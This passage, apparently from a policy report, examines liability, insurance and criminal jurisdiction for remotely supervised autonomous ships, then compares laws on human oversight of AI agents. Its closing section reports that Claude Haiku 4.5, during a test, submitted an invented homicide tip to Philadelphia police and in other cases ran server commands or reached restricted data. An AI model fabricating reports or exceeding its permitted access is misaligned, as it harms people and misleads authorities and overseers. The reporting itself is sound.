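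Insurers have so far said little publicly about which liability rule they want. The International Union of Marine Insurance's *Report from IMO's Legal Committee (LEG 112)* covers the committee's March 2025 session. Its passage on autonomous ships gives the committee's new timetable but does not propose a liability rule.

An insurer can price a liability of up to 6.34 million SDR for property damage caused by the example ship, even without much accident history, because it knows the most it could lose. It cannot do this for a centre or software maker whose liability has no cap. The insurer of a centre supervising six ships would also have to consider a power cut that caused several accidents at once, each with its own claimants. CMI warns that moving liability from shipowners to technology producers would raise significant questions for the present insurance system.

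A policy is useful to the other owner only if the insurer pays. P&I clubs commonly reimburse a shipowner only after the shipowner has paid the claim, which a bankrupt shipowner may be unable to do. The Bunkers Convention avoids this by allowing direct claims against the insurer, but the 1910 convention has no such rule. In April 2026, the Legal Committee discussed a sinking after which claimants could not effectively enforce their insurance claims. LISCR reports concern in the committee that some registries lack the capacity to check insurers properly.

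State C can reduce this risk without waiting for a new treaty. EU countries already require most foreign ships of 300 gross tonnage or more to have insurance up to the LLMC limits when they enter port. State C could adopt the same requirement and ask for written confirmation that the policy covers remote operation, autonomous operation and mistakes by an outside centre.

### The Legal Committee's timetable

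Any international change to these rules would normally begin in IMO's Legal Committee. CMI presented its paper there in 2024. According to CMI, the committee broadly agreed that it would have to consider liability in depth, preferably once the MASS Code was available.

The Code then took longer than planned. Haynes Boone's *New Roadmap from IMO for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* describes an earlier timetable, under which the Legal Committee was to assess the finished voluntary Code by spring 2025 and consider whether treaties needed amendments or agreed interpretations. Instead, at its March 2025 session, the committee moved its dates to match the safety committee's (IMO, *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)*, 2025).

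In April 2026, the Legal Committee adopted another revised timetable but did not support a proposal to set up a working group on autonomous ships at its next session. According to LISCR, it considered a working group premature until the safety committee had made further progress on the Code.

That was a reasonable position in April, but the safety committee adopted the Code five weeks later. Delay is now a problem because the binding Code could enter into force in 2032, and an amendment to a liability treaty can take many years to attract enough ratifications. An agreed interpretation of "fault of the vessel" would be quicker. The committee could start on one at its next session, using the defect case and the specialist firm's position as test questions. It could leave the argument about strict liability until ships like the example have some accident records.

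## When the supervisor can be punished personally

The Company and its insurer pay most of the compensation for the example collision, but a criminal court may seek to punish an individual. If a sailor on the other vessel died, prosecutors would have a reason to investigate Captain Moreau and the operator, and a maritime authority might reconsider Moreau's certificate. IMO's Code has no rules on either step, so the outcome depends on national criminal law and on treaties that determine which country may act.

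### Offences written for people aboard

Some maritime offences do not cover people who work in an office. Under section 58 of the UK's Merchant Shipping Act 1995, a master or seaman who endangers a ship or a life by neglecting a duty can go to prison for up to two years, but only for conduct "while on board his ship or in its immediate vicinity". If State A had copied this section, Moreau could not be guilty of the offence, although a master who made the same mistake on the bridge could be.

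The British regulations on preventing collisions have no such limit. If a ship breaks the collision rules, the owner, the master and anyone responsible for its conduct at the time each commit an offence, unless they show that they took all reasonable precautions. The general law of homicide may also apply, because a grossly negligent order can cause a death however far away the supervisor is. A prosecutor who cannot use the endangerment offence might therefore charge the supervisor with manslaughter, a far more serious offence.

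The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a similar problem. Petrig (2021) argues that automation unsettles the convention's provisions on maritime crime, including those on jurisdiction, because it changes how, when and where people take part in operating a vessel.

### A collision in State C's waters

State C has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which can extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, so it can make a fatal collision there a crime. Under Article 27 of the convention, it should not make arrests or investigate aboard a passing foreign ship unless, for example, the consequences of the crime extend to State C. But the article concerns crimes committed "on board the ship", and Moreau gave orders from State B. The article therefore does not clearly restrict State C from charging Moreau, and it does not help State C make an arrest.

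State C's police could board the ship and seize its computers. If a master had been aboard, they could have arrested the master the same evening, but they have to ask State B to extradite Moreau. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. If State B refuses, Moreau can keep working but may have to avoid State C, and any country that would extradite Moreau to State C, for years.

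Stępień and Rivera León (2025), in *Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping*, trace the difficulty of enforcing the law against shore staff to an old assumption that the people a coastal State wants to control are on the ship. They suggest agreements that would treat shore staff as if they were in the coastal State's territorial sea, backed by extradition and a duty on governments to assist each other. Even then, they expect that enforcement against people in a distant centre would often be impossible in practice.

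An older treaty, the 1952 Brussels convention on penal jurisdiction in collisions, might stop State C from prosecuting at all, because it reserves most prosecutions to the flag State. It has 72 parties, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules Relating to Penal Jurisdiction*. The convention does not apply in ports or inland waters, but it applies in the territorial sea unless a country reserved the right to prosecute there when it joined. State C's lawyers should check for that reservation before drafting a charge.

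### Two miles further out

The 1952 convention was a reaction to a 1926 collision on the high seas, in which the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish vessel and eight people died. Turkey convicted the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927, on its president's casting vote, that Turkey had broken no rule of international law. Shipping interests disliked the prospect of prosecution by any country whose citizens had been harmed, and governments later reversed the result by treaty.

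Article 97 of the Law of the Sea Convention now contains the rule. After a collision on the high seas, only the flag State and the accused's State of nationality may bring penal or disciplinary proceedings against "the master or any other person in the service of the ship". Under article 58, the same rule applies in a coastal State's exclusive economic zone, which can extend to 200 nautical miles. Moving the example collision from 11 to 13 miles off State C therefore changes which States may prosecute.

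To separate the possible claims, suppose that Moreau is a citizen of State D. The table leaves the 1952 convention aside.

| State | Collision 11 miles off State C | Collision 13 miles off State C | Can its police arrest Moreau at work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the flag State | May prosecute | May prosecute | Only with State B's consent |
| B, where the centre is | May prosecute for conduct on its soil | May not, if article 97 covers Moreau | Yes |
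| C, the coastal State | May prosecute | May not, if article 97 covers Moreau | Only with State B's consent |
| D, Moreau's own State | May prosecute if its law covers citizens' conduct abroad | May prosecute on the same condition | Only with State B's consent |

At 13 miles, the only country whose police can enter the centre may have no right to bring charges, and the two countries that have that right cannot make an arrest there. The problem would largely disappear if Moreau were a citizen of State B, but a company that recruits masters internationally cannot count on that.

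### Whether shore staff are "in the service of the ship"

Article 97 names the master, so Moreau is probably covered if State A's law recognises a master ashore. It is less certain that the operator is covered, because they work for a specialist firm and may never have seen the ship.

Halog and Margat (2025), in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, argue that remote staff are not a ship's "crew" under article 94, though they acknowledge that most writers disagree. Their main reason is that this part of the convention applies to the sea, and the staff are on land. They do not apply the argument to article 97, where it would be weaker because that article depends on where the collision happened, which was at sea. Its phrase "any other person in the service of the ship" is also wider than "crew" and does not mention being aboard.

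A 1999 judgment by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea about the tanker *Saiga* also supports including the operator. The tribunal treated a ship, everything on it and "every person involved or interested in its operations" as one entity linked to the flag State. Halog and Margat object that the judges, writing long before anyone operated a ship from an office, were thinking of people and cargo physically connected with a ship.

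Article 97 is better read as covering Moreau and the operator, because it was meant to protect people who navigate ships from prosecution by a series of foreign governments, and moving the controls ashore does not remove that risk. Including the developer who wrote the steering software would stretch the article's wording too far. A system administrator who reroutes the data link during a voyage is a borderline case.

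This reading takes a substantial power from State B. As The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Ships* points out, the country where a remote master is physically present can ordinarily apply its territorial jurisdiction. When governments drafted the rule, a ship on the high seas was in no country's territory, so reserving prosecutions to two States did not take territorial jurisdiction from any other State. A prosecutor in State B could reasonably argue that a negligent act in an office there is a local matter, wherever its effects are felt.

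State B keeps important powers on either reading. Article 97 protects people in the ship's service, and it is hard to describe a company that employs them as being in that service itself. State B could therefore prosecute the specialist firm under State B's workplace safety law for leaving only one operator on duty when State A's permit required two. State B's police can also secure evidence when another State asks for help.

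State A, by contrast, can pass laws about the centre but cannot enforce them there without permission. Halog and Margat conclude that a flag State should not be allowed to register a ship controlled from another country, because it could not control that ship effectively. Such a ban would go too far, since countries routinely rely on each other to make arrests and collect evidence. But before registering the ship, State A should extend its inspection agreement with State B to cover arrests, access to staff and records, and which country prosecutes first. The agreement should also deal with repeated trials. The human right not to be tried twice for the same offence generally applies only within one country, so an acquittal in State A would not necessarily protect Moreau from trial in State D.

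### Losing the right to work

Moreau may have more to fear from losing a master's certificate than from a fine. Under article 97, only the State that issued a certificate may withdraw it after a collision on the high seas, and only after due legal process. If State D issued Moreau's certificate, State D decides whether to withdraw it, even though the ship, the centre and the damage are all more closely linked to other countries.

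State A can still withdraw the endorsement by which it recognises a foreign certificate on its own ships. Moreau could then no longer command the example ship. But if the centre supervises ships under five flags, Moreau could still command a ship registered elsewhere, unless that flag State had heard about the case and acted on it. The agreement between States A and B should therefore require each to notify the other flag States that use the centre of such cases.

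A State that issues a separate certificate for remote operation could suspend only that certificate until the holder has retrained for the particular failure. The holder could keep their seagoing qualification, because an officer who misread a badly designed console is not necessarily unsafe on a bridge.

### Whether the fair treatment guidelines help

A master accused of a crime abroad can spend months in custody. IMO's *Guidelines on Fair Treatment of Seafarers Detained in Connection with Alleged Crimes* (2025) provide non-binding advice on such cases. A joint group from IMO and the International Labour Organization completed them in 2024, and IMO's Legal Committee adopted them the following March. Under the guidelines, a State that detains a seafarer should provide interpreters and access to lawyers and consuls, consider alternatives to custody before trial, and preserve evidence so that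 the seafarer does not have to stay in the country longer than necessary. It should not detain a master solely because of the master's status on board.

Read literally, the guidelines do not cover Moreau. They define a seafarer as someone who is employed or engaged or works "in any capacity on board a ship". A footnote explains that these words refer to the place of employment, not necessarily to the place of the alleged crime. The guidelines can therefore cover a sailor arrested in a port café, but the footnote makes Moreau's exclusion clearer because Moreau's place of employment is an office.

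The gap matters if State B detains Moreau, because the guidelines are meant for people under investigation in a foreign country. Moreau would need an interpreter and a consul as much as a sailor would. General human rights treaties would still protect Moreau from arbitrary detention and an unfair trial, but police and prosecutors with no maritime experience would lack the practical advice that IMO wrote for them.

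The Legal Committee agreed to keep the guidelines under review, so it could add people who operate a ship from a remote centre. State B could apply them to everyone in the centre now. Neither step would guarantee good treatment. LISCR reports that IMO's Secretary-General told the committee in April 2026 that serious cases were continuing, including long imprisonment without a fair trial.

### What the logs have to prove

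Whether Moreau or the operator deserves punishment depends largely on whether they could have prevented the collision. The logging rules in section 9.10 of the Code were written for analysing performance, failures and incidents, and a criminal court would need more detail on some points than an engineer would.

| Question for the court | Records that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What could the operator have known? | The picture and alerts that the console actually displayed |
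| Was there enough time? | The times of first detection, first alert and last safe turn |
| Could an order reach the ship? | The delay and capacity of the link, and the ship's acknowledgement of each order |
| Would the order have worked? | The condition of the override, steering gear and engine |
| Who was in charge? | The recorded acceptance of command and the location of control |
| What else needed attention? | Alerts and orders for every other ship on that console |

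Paragraph 9.10.4 calls for a complete record of the ship's operations. A company could satisfy it by keeping a separate log for each ship, without ever recording the last item in the table. The example ship's log would then show an operator doing nothing, and only the other ship's log would show that the operator was fighting a fire.

The ship's and the centre's clocks also have to agree. Suppose the ship's log shows an alert sent at 03:10:00 and the centre's log shows the operator ordering a turn at 03:10:50. The operator appears to have taken 50 seconds, but if the centre's clock was 20 seconds fast, the true figure was 30. If the last safe moment to turn was 40 seconds after the alert, that error would make a timely order look late. The Company should synchronise the clocks and record any difference between them before every voyage.

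IMO's Code applies the SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, the maritime equivalent of an aircraft's black box, to every autonomous ship. These recorders capture conversation on the bridge, but the example ship's bridge is empty and the useful conversation takes place in the centre. Under paragraph 18.2.2, the centre should keep its data in tamper-proof storage and consider the requirements for voyage recorders, but a flag State can waive this provision. State A should require microphones in the control room and should not waive the storage rule.

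The minimum storage period of 30 days is too short for a cross-border criminal case, because a formal request for evidence from State C to State B can take months. The Company should therefore be required to preserve all the data automatically after a collision, a near miss or a failed override, until the authorities allow its deletion. Paragraph 9.10.5 of the Code, which covers access to the data, does not mention the accused. Moreau needs a copy as much as investigators do, particularly because the specialist firm that holds the records may have an interest in blaming Moreau.

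Even a complete equipment log cannot show whether the operator was looking at the screen. Camera footage could, and it might be as useful for defending an attentive operator as for prosecuting a distracted one. Constant filming at work is intrusive, so the centre could overwrite the recordings after a short period unless an incident occurs, and bar managers from using them for anything except investigating incidents.

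### What official investigations look for

Investigators have not yet had a collision like the one in the example to examine. Under article 94, the flag State must hold an inquiry after a casualty on the high seas that kills or seriously injures another State's nationals or seriously damages another State's ships. IMO's compulsory code on casualty investigation separates safety inquiries from assigning blame, so that witnesses will speak more freely.

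The nearest maritime precedent involves a crewed ship. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its GPS antenna had come loose, the receiver had switched to estimating the position, and the autopilot had followed the estimate for more than 30 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the officers had relied too heavily on the automation and that one had missed several signs of trouble. It also blamed the company's training, the design of the bridge system, and the procedures for using that system.

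An inquiry can identify several causes of an accident, but a criminal court usually decides whether one defendant committed one offence, and it considers the design of the bridge system only as part of the defence. If the prosecutor has charged nobody else, a conviction can make it seem that the defendant alone caused the accident.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technical system and the firm behind it.

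Elish starts from the fact that control in an automated system is spread among designers, managers, software and an operator. Legal authorities and the public, however, still look for an individual who was in control. The operator is the easiest to find because they are closest to the accident and often have the formal duty to intervene. Certification can strengthen this tendency. Elish observed that if an autopilot has behaved as its certificate allows, the pilot is the only part of the system that officials can describe as having malfunctioned. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters for AI, finds the same pattern in accounts of the Chernobyl accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

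Moreau is an obvious candidate for personal punishment, because the capability gap could leave a master with full responsibility but without the means to exercise it. If the software behaved as approved and every certificate was in order, investigators might find nothing to criticise except the master's conduct.

However, an operator who is a convenient target can also be seriously negligent. Judging this requires examining what the operator could have done in the particular case, and the best-known case is less favourable to the operator than many summaries suggest.

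### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her and did not predict her path correctly. When it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber had built in this delay to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

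Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down for much of the trip. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

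Only Vasquez was prosecuted. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. It told investigators that it regretted the death and had changed its safety programme, and it later sold the self-driving business.

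*Unsafe at any AUC* presents the prosecution as a moral crumple zone, since the software had also failed to identify Herzberg. The paper is right that the law acted selectively. Only the lowest-ranking participant faced a charge, although official investigators had found serious failings in the company. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and an attentive driver could probably have reacted in the seconds when Herzberg was visible.

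The ship's operator in the link failure described earlier had a much better excuse than the car's operator in Tempe, because the order to turn never reached the ship. Convicting the ship's operator would fit Elish's description far more closely than the Tempe conviction does. The decisive evidence would be the record of the data link, rather than video of the operator as in Tempe.

### How people divide blame

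Experiments only partly support the idea that people instinctively blame the human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, contrasts two earlier results. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the automated driver less. Franklin and colleagues found that participants blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested. Which driver people blame more seems to depend on what they are comparing. A court dividing responsibility between Moreau's operator and the software for a single collision would be closer to the situation Awad and colleagues studied.

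People sometimes blame companies and governments too. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash caused by an autonomous vehicle than for one caused by a human driver. None of these results can predict a verdict, because participants read a short description and did not hear weeks of evidence or a judge's explanation of the law.

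A console can also affect how responsible its users feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible responses, but an AI system limited some participants to four, two or one. The paper recommends designs that stop overseers from treating the AI as a moral agent and that give overseers the knowledge and influence that moral responsibility requires.

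The experiment points to another weakness in an ordinary log. If the console recommends only one turn to Moreau's operator and the operator accepts it, the log records a human decision. The Company should also log which alternatives the console offered, because a prosecutor may otherwise assume the operator chose among several.

There is still a case for some personal punishment. A master aboard who takes a foolish risk may drown, but a remote supervisor like Moreau does not face that danger. Stępień and Rivera León warn that remote and automated decisions make sanctions less of a deterrent, and punishing only companies would weaken deterrence further. But operators who expect prosecution for honest mistakes will hide near misses, which are the best source of information on how remote supervision fails.

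### Britain's immunity for the person in charge

Road law can limit a supervisor's liability. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a role called the user-in-charge, a person in a vehicle who could take control while an approved self-driving feature is driving. This person is generally immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the vehicle is driven, such as speeding or dangerous driving. If the vehicle signals that the person must take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out. The immunity does not cover matters such as insurance.

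A licensed company takes on much of the responsibility. For each approved vehicle, an "authorised self-driving entity" must answer for how the self-driving feature behaves. A licensed operator must oversee journeys with no user-in-charge. Regulators can fine these firms, and withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. The government has aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

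Shipping could not copy the immunity without changing supervisors' duties. Under the Act, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it with a view to immediate intervention, so the person in charge is not blamed for missing a danger they had no duty to look for. IMO's Code, by contrast, keeps the master responsible at all times and calls for operators who are always prepared to take over, so the same immunity would excuse operators who neglected their job.

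Moreau would not qualify under the British wording anyway, because a user-in-charge must be in the vehicle. The rules on licensed operators fit a remote centre better, and State A could copy them now. It could fine the specialist firm for understaffing and make it an offence to conceal a failed override test. A prosecutor could then charge someone other than Moreau, an option that the prosecutor in Tempe concluded was not available.

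### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, creates a role much closer to that of Moreau's operator. Each vehicle without a driver must have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can watch over it remotely but does not have to monitor it continuously. When the vehicle signals that it needs help, the supervisor must assess the manoeuvre it proposes and approve it if appropriate, or deactivate the vehicle if necessary. The supervisor must also respond to reports of technical faults and contact any passengers if the vehicle has stopped.

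The law also sets requirements for the vehicle and its keeper. The vehicle must signal the need for a decision early enough to give the supervisor sufficient time, and must put itself in a minimal-risk condition if the radio link fails. The keeper, who is roughly the owner, must make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks and must insure that person. The keeper must also store data on specified events, including near misses and the supervisor's interventions. The required data include the delay and bandwidth of the connection, which the Code's logging rules do not mention.

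A German supervisor has no general immunity and could be charged with negligent homicide. But a court can compare the supervisor's conduct with a short list of tasks, and that list is easier to apply fairly than the Code's statement that the master is responsible at all times.

The German model would suit a ship in the open ocean, where the software has time to request help and can usually slow down safely. It would work less well near State C, because a ship in a traffic lane cannot stop safely as a car often can at the roadside. The operator's duties also depend mainly on the vehicle detecting that it needs help. In the approach to State C, the software misread the ferry's course and did not request help, so an operator with only the German duties could have watched the collision happen without breaching them.

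State A could combine the two road laws without adopting the British immunity. Its permit would state, for each part of the voyage, whether the operator must watch actively or only respond to requests. State A could prosecute the operator only for neglecting that task when the information and controls were working. The Company would commit a separate offence if it failed to provide them. Moreau would keep the master's duties to rescue people and to refuse an unsafe voyage. This would protect Moreau in State A's courts, but State C could still apply its own criminal law within 12 miles of its coast. States that expect these ships in their waters would have to adopt similar rules.

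## What law now requires of people who oversee AI agents

German law gives the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle a short list of tasks, but most people who oversee AI agents at work have no such list. The EU has adopted detailed rules on human oversight of AI, but they do not apply yet and will cover only some uses. Singapore has published voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents, and California has barred one defence companies might raise after an AI system causes harm.

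### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the provider of an AI system, usually its developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it (article 14). The deployer, which uses the system, must choose those people (article 26). Both articles cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan.

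Under article 14, the design must let overseers do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
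- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state

The MASS Code has much the same requirement for a ship's console. Neither the Code nor article 14 specifies how much time the person should have. A stop button is less useful with an agent than with software that only gives advice. If a recruitment agent sends 400 rejection emails by mistake, the overseer can prevent the next one, but some of the 400 applicants may have accepted other jobs by the time anyone notices. A pause before the emails go out would help more, but article 14 does not expressly require one.

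Under article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article sets no minimum training hours and requires no test, whereas the British pilot scheme for remote ship operators starts with a 40-hour course. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it may endanger people's health, safety or rights. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, compared with a minimum of 30 days under the MASS Code.

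The overseer must be a human being, but the deployer need not publish a name, and several people can share the job. The Act specifies the number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

A provider or deployer that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). The Act sets no fine for the overseer. An employee who approves every decision without reading it may be breaking their employment contract, but the company breaches the Act only if it chose, trained or supported that employee badly.

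None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the listed high-risk uses as 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

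Even then, many agents will fall outside the rules. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the listed uses include employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border management. Writing ordinary business software is not on the list. The two articles will also do little for Captain Moreau, because the Act leaves marine equipment largely to separate safety legislation.

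Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where such decisions are allowed, the person affected can usually ask for a human to intervene. European data protection regulators expect that human to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a clerk who can only confirm it does not qualify.

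National law and the revised product liability rules determine who compensates a victim, because the AI Act does not. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI.

### Singapore's guidance and California's barred defence

Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. MDDI, the country's digital ministry, describes it as the first of its kind in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists the framework's four steps: limiting an agent's powers after assessing the risks, keeping humans accountable at critical points, applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, and informing and training users.

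The first step is the most useful addition to the European approach, because an overseer has less to watch if the agent can read a customer's account but cannot move money out of it. However, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, describes the framework as a best-practice guide, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. A court might still treat it as evidence of what a careful company does, much as a court in State C might use the MASS Code.

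California's law, Assembly Bill 316, is binding but much narrower. Under the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Suppose a wholesaler's purchasing agent cancels a restaurant's standing order, and the restaurant has to close for a weekend. A defendant in a negligence case can sometimes escape liability if someone else's independent and unforeseeable act came between its own carelessness and the damage. AB 316 stops the wholesaler from arguing that its own agent was that someone else. The restaurant still has to prove its case, for example by showing that the wholesaler tested the agent badly or gave it too much power.

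The wholesaler keeps its other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. It can also argue that other people or companies were at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The wholesaler cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no careful company could have foreseen what the agent did. Judges will find it difficult to separate these arguments, because a good lawyer will try to present the first as the second.

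The word "used" might also cover an employee who was overseeing the agent. In practice the restaurant would sue the employer, which is vicariously liable and has more money. California's Labor Code also generally requires employers to cover losses employees incur in doing their jobs, but a freelance overseer would not have that protection.

Courts may reach the same result without a statute. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

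| Rule | Names a person? | Sets a qualification? | Requires a working override? | Settles who pays? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, article 14 | No | No | Yes, including a way to stop the system | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, article 26 | Requires human overseers, but no published name | Necessary competence and training, with no set level | Overseers need authority; the provider supplies the controls | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
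| General Data Protection Regulation, article 22 | Gives a right to human intervention in many cases | Not in the text | The reviewer must be able to change the decision | Another article makes the organisation pay for damage from a breach | Since 2018 |
| Singapore's framework | Recommends human accountability at critical points | Recommends training | Recommends technical controls | No | Voluntary |
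| California's AB 316 | No | No | No | Only in part, by barring one defence | Since January 2026 |

Only the Singapore framework deals specifically with agents. None of the five requires an organisation to record who was overseeing an AI system at a given moment, whereas a ship's log would record who was master.

### How closely people check agents' work

Much of the evidence on how people oversee agents comes from software companies, where agents do a lot of the work and each change leaves a record. A developer or an agent proposes a change as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reads before it becomes part of the product.

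*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized business software company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

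The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

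These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but by the end was approving roughly twice as many without comment.

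An investigator could not tell from the record of a silent approval whether the reviewer spent 20 minutes or two seconds on it. The reviewer may have read 60 lines carefully and found nothing wrong, and half of all pull requests were already approved silently before the target.

The study found no sign that lighter review let more errors through. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed about the same. In the two weeks after completing an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the errors that lead to a reversal. Damage may also take longer to appear. The researchers treat the result as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects and outages.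 The company was also unusually well placed, with no limits on its spending on AI tools.

Other research suggests that checking AI-written code can take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. It also cites a study that found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review and that the humans involved often steer the agent instead of examining its code independently.

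*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 89% checked whether the AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. For some tasks, between 13% and 23% let AI write review comments without human involvement. Heavier workloads seem to lead developers to adopt AI for review, but the survey does not support the idea that using it removes the difficulty of keeping up.

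A pull request can wait until someone has time to read it, but people overseeing a working agent may have to approve an action while the agent is paused. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. If nearly all of the requests were harmless, users were right to approve nearly all of them. The useful figure would be the share of harmful requests that users refused, which can't be calculated from the approval rate.

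An Anthropic study from February 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be the better way to supervise reversible work, but it does not protect anyone from an irreversible action that takes a second.

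### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

During an automated test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The test required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit sending forms. The model found the police's tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

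Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received “false homicide tip”* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

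The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server or reached restricted data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

The company took responsibility for the tip. It met police officials, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The company also briefed the White House, notified the agencies concerned, began changing its training, and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) adds that the Trump administration warned AI companies to secure their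 systems.

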